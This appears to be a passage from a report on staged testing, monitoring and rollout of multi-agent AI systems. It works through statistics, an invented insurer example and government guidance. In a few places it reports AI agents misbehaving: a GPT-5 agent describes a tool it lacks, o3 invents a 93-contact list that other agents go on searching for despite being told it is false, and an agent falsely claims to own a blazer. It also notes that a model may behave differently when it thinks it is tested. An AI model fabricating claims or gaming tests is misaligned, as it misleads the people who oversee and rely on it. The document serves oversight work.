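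Suppose the transport agent makes 200 bookings a month, and planners corrected 10% of them in the first months. The company should then expect about 20 corrections a month, with a standard deviation of about four. It could investigate whenever there are 33 or more in a month, which would rarely happen by chance. This would usually catch a rise to 20% within a month but would probably miss a rise to 12%, so a monthly alarm works best alongside a running total. Over six months, a 12% rate would produce about 144 corrections instead of 120, which is more than two standard deviations above the baseline.

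A change in the number of corrections can have several causes. It might rise because a haulier has redesigned its booking form, because the agent's memory has filled with outdated notes, or because a new planner is stricter. It might fall because the agent has improved or because the planners have stopped checking. Planted errors help distinguish these last two explanations, because planners who have become careless will catch fewer of them.

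Unknown failures are harder to monitor because nobody has a measure for them. In addition to reading conversations, Andon Labs ran separate agents that looked for obvious misbehaviour in short, overlapping stretches of messages. It also occasionally gave a more capable model larger parts of the history to review. The short stretches were easy to check but often lacked the context needed to tell whether a claim was true. One agent, running on GPT-5, described in detail a tool that filled shopping carts on Amazon. Someone reading only the conversation could easily have believed it, but Petersson's co-founder, Axel Backlund, was suspicious because he knew the agent had no such tool.

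Monitoring can also look for false claims that spread between agents, as happened in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents from different developers share a group chat and files. In 2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have made the empty file look suspicious.

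The manufacturer could also give suppliers, drivers and factory staff an easy way to report anything odd, and have someone read the full records of a random sample of jobs each week. Customers and suppliers may notice problems that don't appear in the agents' logs. Someone must be responsible for acting on the reports, so that early warnings are not missed as they were before the Hugging Face break-in.

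A model update can suddenly make the baseline obsolete. The manufacturer may not control when this happens, because many organisations now buy agents from suppliers or receive them as part of ordinary office software. It should ask its supplier for advance notice of changes and the option to keep the old version while it tests the new one. It can replay a fixed set of past jobs through both versions, then give the new one a small share of live work. It should test all four agents together, even if only one has a new model, because the others may depend on how the old model behaved. It should not change the prompts and tools in the same week, or it will have the same difficulty as Anthropic in explaining any improvement.

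### What incident reports and industry experience add

An organisation can also learn from other organisations' failures. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database compile reports, largely from the news, of harm or near misses involving AI. One well-described incident can reveal a failure mode that no analyst had imagined. The case of the invented contact list, for instance, is a good reason to test what agents do when a file is empty.

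Incident reports are much less useful for estimating likelihood. They don't record how many systems ran without trouble, and they over-represent failures that make good stories. Suppose companies' agents cause 1,000 duplicate orders and 10 spectacular disasters in a year, and journalists report half of the disasters but only 1 in 500 of the duplicate orders. A database of those reports would contain five disasters and two duplicate orders, so disasters would make up 71% of the reports but only 1% of the failures. Reports might also increase because more people are using agents or because journalists have become more interested in them. Bengio and colleagues find a similar gap in the evidence on AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images, where many cases are on record but there is limited systematic data on how common or severe they are.

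Impressions of Andon Labs' businesses can depend heavily on which story someone reads. In May 2026, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered a café in Stockholm. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a report that the company's San Francisco shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Both stories may be accurate, since they concern different businesses at different times, but neither shows a typical month drawn from complete financial records. The companies' own reports are selective too. Odd incidents, such as an agent's false claim to own a blazer, are more memorable than small recurring errors, such as ordering slightly too much lemonade every week, even if the recurring errors cost more.

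The industry consultations behind the August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues help correct this bias because they cover ordinary use as well as failures. Reid and colleagues found that agents inside companies mostly helped staff with work that a person could review or a program could check, such as research and coding. Customer-facing agents usually had narrow jobs and strict limits, such as extracting information from documents or answering questions from a handbook.

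These companies rarely connected agents deliberately. When a customer's query did pass from one agent to another, it was usually handed off only once. The second agent received the whole original context, and often only one agent was active at a time. This leaves little opportunity for the misunderstandings and cascades that worry Reid and colleagues. If the companies report few multi-agent failures, that may be because they have hardly any multi-agent systems, so their experience is weak evidence that such systems are safe.

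The consultations were also small. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for the consultations and describe the results as a snapshot of a fast-changing market. Companies with embarrassing failures may have been less willing to talk, and the group may not have included those with the most experimental systems. Still, the finding that deliberately connected agents were rare is plausible. The manufacturer's four agents, which pass work to one another across several departments, would put it ahead of most of the organisations consulted. It would therefore have few comparable deployments to study and would have to rely mainly on its own pilot for field evidence.

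## Deciding when to move to the next stage

A pilot ends with a decision about whether the agents get more work, more authority or neither. Reid and colleagues recommend raising exposure in stages so that organisations find failures while the consequences are still "contained and reversible". The recommendation depends on four premises:

1. Early failures are cheap and reversible.
2. Behaviour at low exposure is a guide to behaviour at higher exposure.
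3. Each stage tests the assumptions of the one before.
4. Someone will stop when results disagree.

There is a serious objection to each of them.

### Early failures are cheap and reversible

A wrong order in a simulation wastes some computing time, and in a pilot with two friendly suppliers it may cost a cancellation fee. But a failure that does little harm to the company can do a lot to someone else. Suppose an insurer's agent wrongly rejects a claim during a pilot and a supervisor pays it three weeks later. By then, the claimant may have missed a rent payment. Some people don't know that a test is going on, such as those the AI Security Institute's agents acted against in August.

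Launching without a pilot would expose more people to the same agents with less supervision. That is a good reason to prefer a pilot to an immediate launch, but not to more sandbox testing or to leaving the work with people. It also leaves open what the organisation owes to the people it exposes to the agents.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), advises organisations to tell users that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and how it uses their data, to obtain explicit consent for the data where necessary, and to name a person to contact if something goes wrong. This advice covers ordinary deployment. A pilot should probably offer more protection, because someone who agrees to share data has not agreed to take part in an experiment. The insurer could let claimants choose a human handler without a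 longer wait, compensate anyone the agents harm, and exclude from the pilot any claims where a delay would do lasting damage. Claimants who accept the agents may differ from those who refuse, which would make the pilot less representative, but the insurer can compare the two groups' claims to see how much this matters.

### Behaviour at low exposure is a guide to behaviour at higher exposure

The behavior of a group of agents can change abruptly as the group grows. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), populations of agents had to agree on one of two words. A single agent running on a Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in populations of six or more. A tester who stopped at five agents would have predicted the wrong outcome for larger populations. With some other models and words, size still affected the result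 at around 10,000 agents.

The manufacturer could have a similar problem. Suppose each agent accepts a doubtful figure once three colleagues have endorsed it, and each colleague endorses a wrong figure 10% of the time, independently of the others. With four agents, all three colleagues have to endorse the wrong figure, which happens in 0.1% of cases. With 20 equally reliable agents, only three of the 19 colleagues have to endorse it, which happens in about 29% of cases.

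This example also suggests a reply, because anyone who has measured how a single agent responds to its colleagues can predict the jump. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes recent work that predicts the behaviour of whole populations from that of individual agents. It stresses that testers need to know whether an agent responds to the number of its contacts who hold a view or to the fraction who do. If the manufacturer's agents waited for a majority instead of for three colleagues, adding agents would make them safer.

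Testers can also increase the number of agents before anyone is exposed to harm. Reid and colleagues (2026) advise starting in a sandbox with few agents and a limited range of actions, then slowly adding complexity. If the manufacturer plans to use 20 agents, it can simulate 6, 10, 20 and even 40 before the pilot.

Testers may get some warning of a tipping point. Systems close to one often take longer to recover from small disturbances, so each measurement is more like the previous one. *Human Values Matter* (2026) applies this idea to simulated communities of agents. The correlation between successive measurements was 0.985 in one condition and 0.958 in another. If disturbances fade at a constant rate, half of one would remain after about 46 steps in the first condition and 16 in the second. A company could disturb its own simulation, for example by cancelling an order, and check whether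 recovery slows as it adds agents. But some systems change abruptly without slowing down first, so a fast recovery doesn't prove that a system is safe.

### Each stage tests the assumptions of the one before

Simulation results depend on the invented purchasing software behaving like the real software, which the sandbox checks by using a copy of the real software. Sandbox results depend on simulated suppliers answering like real ones, which the pilot checks. Pilot results depend on the system performing as well with less supervision, which is tested only after launch.

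These checks work only if the same system goes through every stage, which rarely happens. Engineers reword prompts, suppliers update models, and agents accumulate memories. Fixing a problem found in a test also changes the system and weakens the evidence from earlier tests, but an organisation that started again after every change would never finish.

A reasonable compromise is to repeat as much testing as the change warrants. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a growing collection of known failures and near misses and replaying it first, which is quick and is particularly good at catching damage from edits to prompts, memory or tools. The replay can't reveal a failure that nobody has seen before, so larger changes need more. The manufacturer might adopt these rules:

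| Change | What the manufacturer repeats |
|---|---|
| New wording in one agent's prompt | The known failures, then a short sandbox run with all four agents |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Hazard analysis of the new actions, then the full sandbox test |
| A new model in any agent | Every stage, starting with simulation |
| A supplier replaces its sales staff with an agent | Every stage, because the system now includes an agent the company doesn't control |

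Singapore updated its framework in May 2026 with similar advice. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the update recommends robust change management so that small modifications do not cascade into larger effects as systems become more complex.

### Someone will stop when results disagree

The weakest premise is probably that a company will stop when a test goes badly. By the time a pilot produces a bad result, the company may have announced a launch date and reassigned staff. Staging can make stopping harder, since every stage the system passes adds to the money already spent and to people's confidence in it. Managers can also explain away a disagreement between the sandbox and pilot results, because the sandbox really was a little unrealistic and the failed cases really were unusual.

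The usual remedy is to decide in advance what result will stop the project. Kaur recommends registering the kinds of harm, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before the deployment decision. Whoever wrote the criteria can still ignore or rewrite them, but rewriting them after a bad result leaves a record that a board, an insurer or a court can read later. Kaur adds that independent evaluators are also needed, because better methods don't remove the conflict of interest when a company judges its own system.

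With these precautions, the case for staging is strong for failures that are fairly common, grow gradually and can be undone. It is much weaker for rare, sudden and irreversible ones, which may not appear until the last stage.

### Combining evidence from different stages

If a simulation and a sandbox test both go well, the second result should add to the company's confidence. How much it adds depends on whether the two tests could have failed for the same reason.

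Suppose an unacceptable system passes each test 10% of the time and an acceptable system always passes. A company that starts with a 50% probability that its system is unacceptable should lower this to about 9% after one pass. If the tests are independent, an unacceptable system passes two of them 1% of the time, and the probability falls to about 1% after the second pass.

Now suppose that both stages use the same LLM judge, and that there is an 8% chance that the judge can't recognise this system's failures at all. Each test on its own is as accurate as before, but an unacceptable system now passes both about 8% of the time. The second pass therefore lowers the probability that the system is unacceptable only from 9% to 7.4%. A hundred more tests with the same judge would leave it at 7.4%, but a single test with a different judge could lower it further.

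A shared model or scenario writer has the same effect. If one engineer writes the scenarios for both stages and never thinks of a supplier who replies in German, neither stage will include one. Kaur similarly argues that if a model follows one strategy whenever it thinks it is being tested, all the tests together reveal no more about its safety than that strategy does.

Combining evidence also requires deciding what to do when one kind is missing. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. It describes a hypothetical robot that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object, because the simulation idealised the grip and the timing. More simulated tests would not have helped. The rule is strict, but it prevents an organisation from using extensive evidence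 on one question to compensate for a lack of evidence on another.

When two stages give different results, the company should run the same cases in both environments, have a person score the outputs that the judge scored, and read the failures one by one. It should not average the results, because the average describes neither setting.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an insurer wants three agents to settle claims for minor damage. One reads the claim, one checks the policy and one prepares the payment. The insurer expects 50,000 claims a month and counts any wrong payment as a failure. Before testing, it sets a safety factor of 3, meaning it will stop if the failure rate in the sandbox is more than three times the rate in simulation.

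| Stage | Failures | What the insurer may conclude | What it may not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 6 in 600 (1%) | The sandbox test can begin, with a predicted rate of at most 3% | That 3% of real payments or fewer will be wrong |
| Sandbox | 20 in 400 (5%) | The prediction failed, so progress stops | That the simulation was useless |
| Sandbox, after a repair | 4 in 400 (1%) | A supervised pilot can begin | That the agents can work alone |
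| Supervised pilot | 0 in 1,000 | With this supervision, the failure rate is probably below about 0.3% | That the rate is zero, or that it will stay below 0.3% with less supervision |

If the true sandbox rate were 3%, the insurer would see 20 or more failures only about 2% of the time. But the result doesn't prove that the safety factor was too small. With only six failures in simulation, the true simulated rate could be as high as 2%, which would have given a limit of about 6%. The insurer stops anyway, because it chose the 3% limit to protect its customers and has no good reason to relax it now. If it had pooled the results of the two stages, it would have found 26 failures in 1,000, or 2.6%, and gone ahead.

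Staff then run the 400 sandbox claims through the simulation. Only five fail there, so the sandbox claims are no harder than the simulated ones and the cause must lie in the environment. Staff read the 20 sandbox failures and find that in 14 of them the payment software timed out and the agent paid twice. They change the software to refuse a second payment on the same claim. They retest on 400 new claims, because retesting on the old ones would mainly show that the repair works on the cases that prompted it. Four of the new claims fail, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the failure rate, below the limit.

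In the pilot, claims officers check every payment before it goes out, and no wrong payment leaves the company in 1,000 claims. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong payments is about 0.3%, or up to 150 a month at 50,000 claims a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the payments and who they harm, which the test can't determine.

The pilot's clean result also needs investigating because it disagrees with the retest, which had four failures. If the failure rate were the same in both, the chance of all four failures occurring in the retest would be less than 1%. The log of drafts shows that officers corrected nine payments before sending them, which explains the difference. The agents' own failure rate was therefore 0.9%, and without the officers they would make about 450 wrong payments a month at full volume.

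The insurer could now expand in steps while keeping each officer's workload the same. If it accepts at most 15 wrong payments a month, an upper bound of 0.3% on the wrong-payment rate lets it handle 5,000 claims in the next month. If none of those leads to a wrong payment, it has 6,000 claims without an error, the bound falls to 0.05%, and it can take on 30,000. After another month without a wrong payment, the bound is below 0.01%, and the full 50,000 claims would imply at most about four wrong payments. However, each of the three bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could reach 15%.

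### Writing the criteria before the tests

A progression criterion should be precise enough that two people who dislike each other would agree on whether the system has met it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends measurable criteria for correctness, safety and compliance. It frames them in terms of the agent's whole course of action, or of results over many runs, instead of a single output. The insurer might write the following before its pilot:

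The agents may handle 5,000 claims a month if, in 1,000 consecutive claims, no wrong payment goes out, officers correct no more than 15 drafts, and the agents complete at least 80% of claims without help. The head of claims risk decides. The pilot runs once, and if it fails, the insurer finds the cause before starting another.

The 80% requirement stops the agents from passing by referring every difficult claim to a person. The limit on corrected drafts stops bad agents from passing because good officers fix their mistakes. The pilot is limited to one attempt because repeated attempts would give a worse system more chances to pass. Even a good system that fails on average once in 1,000 cases would miss the criterion of no failures 63% of the time, so managers would be tempted to try again. But a system that fails three times in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt and a 14% chance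 of passing at least one of three.

The amount of evidence required should rise with what is at stake. An organisation can set Kaur's threshold τ, the fraction to which a test must reduce the odds that the system is unacceptable, separately for each stage. If O₀ is the odds before the test and L is the harm of wrongly going ahead divided by the harm of wrongly waiting, then

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

Wrongly moving a system from simulation to a sealed sandbox does little harm, so L might be 2. If the odds that the move is wrong start out even, the simulation results only have to halve them. For the move from a pilot to full deployment, L might be 100, so the evidence has to be far stronger. An organisation that uses the same pass mark for every stage will therefore either waste effort early or take too much risk later.

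Rollback conditions need the same precision. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a framework for upgrading AI components such as a robot's skills, treats every upgrade as provisional even after activation. Depending on what monitoring shows, the operator can continue, restrict the component, escalate the problem or roll back. Rolling back can mean removing the component at once, returning it to the sandbox, or limiting it to lower-risk settings. The insurer could suspend the agents immediately if they pay anyone more than a fixed sum without approval, and return to the previous month's volume if officers correct more than 2% of drafts in a week.

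Rolling back also requires a way to do the work without the agents. If the insurer has dismissed the staff who used to settle claims, it can't switch off the agents without leaving customers unpaid. Baker McKenzie reports that Singapore's updated framework warns that staff may lose the basic knowledge they need to do critical work by hand when agents fail.

Finally, the plan has to name who decides. IMDA suggests that senior leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data access, product teams define any phased rollout and carry out testing and monitoring, and security teams set basic safeguards and run red teaming. IMDA offers this division only as an illustration, and it leaves the rollout and most of the testing with the product team, which has a deadline to meet. The insurer would do better to give the decision to move forward to someone who gains nothing from an early launch. Any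 officer on duty should be able to roll back without asking permission, because an unnecessary rollback usually does far less harm than a late one.

### Two precedents

Drug trials are the best-known example of staged testing. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen people and mainly examines safety and dosage. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, phase 3 often involves thousands, and phase 4 follows the drug after approval. Kaur recounts that regulators once took a lack of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety. Disasters such as thalidomide led them to require trials large enough to detect the harm in question, with plans registered in advance. The comparison with agents is imperfect because a drug is the same chemical in every phase, trial participants give informed consent, and a regulator outside the company decides on approval.

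OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing text. In February it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Each stage involved a different model, so safe use of one version was only indirect evidence about the next. OpenAI also couldn't have recalled a version once people had downloaded it. And it didn't fully control the timetable, because in August two graduate students published their own model of about the same size as the full GPT-2.

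### What current guidance asks for

Singapore's framework recommends that organisations roll out agents gradually, starting with trained or experienced users, a short list of trusted tools, or lower-risk internal systems. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, another law firm's summary, describes how GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, applied all three limits when it introduced coding agents. In the first phase, only its own employees could use the agents, only on low-risk systems and without external tools. GovTech used this phase to build central logging and monitoring, test its safeguards against attacks, and reduce the burden on the people who approve the agents' actions. The case shows that a large organisation can introduce agents in phases, but it includes no failure rates, so it doesn't show how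 much harm the phases prevented.

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends increasing agents' access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to pull back. Under the guidance, organisations should define in their policies who owns the risk and who is legally accountable, keep earlier versions that they can restore, and prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

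The Five Eyes guidance is more restrictive than Singapore's because it advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, the manufacturer's agents might sort quotes but would not place large orders, however well the pilot went. The guidance recommends expanding autonomy step by step, but it also warns that current evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording, only partly reflect real conditions, and can leave gaps that make reliable validation nearly impossible. If the tests that justify each step are that weak, it makes sense to limit how much autonomy agents can eventually be given.

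The advice on gradual rollout in both documents contains no numbers, so an organisation could follow all of it and still move from a pilot to full deployment after 50 uneventful cases.

### Treating an agent like an apprentice

Reid and colleagues suggest that a company might treat an agent like an apprentice, which would make staging permanent. The agent would start with simple jobs, and the company would keep giving it more responsibility as its record of good work grew.

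Staged testing should work better for agents than for people in some respects. A company can run an agent through 1,000 past cases overnight, repeat the same case 50 times, or test a copy on a dangerous task without risk.

However, a good record is weaker evidence about an agent than about an apprentice. An apprentice remains the same person, but an agent's supplier can replace its model overnight, and the record then describes a system that is no longer in use. Good work on simple jobs is also a poorer guide to harder or different ones, because agents' abilities are so uneven. And if the company makes 50 copies of a successful agent, they will all share any hidden flaw, whereas 50 apprentices would make different mistakes.

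Apprentices also have reasons to be careful that don't apply to agents. Reid and colleagues point out, for instance, that the threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent. An apprentice who isn't sure about an order for 105,000 units may ask a colleague, partly for fear of blame. The company has to build a similar check into an agent's permissions.

One workable form of apprenticeship promotes an agent for one kind of task at a time and counts its record only for that task, model and set of tools. According to Rajah & Tann's summary, the company Dayos already divides its IT support agent's work by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight is. The agent resets passwords by itself, and staff audit the resets every two weeks. It proposes fixes for moderately serious problems but needs approval to carry them out, and it can't change anyone's permissions. An apprenticeship would add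 a way for the agent to earn more autonomy. The manufacturer could let its buying agent send orders below $1,000 after 1,000 drafts that needed no correction, and return it to drafting whenever its model changes. The manager who approves the promotion would be answerable for the orders that follow.
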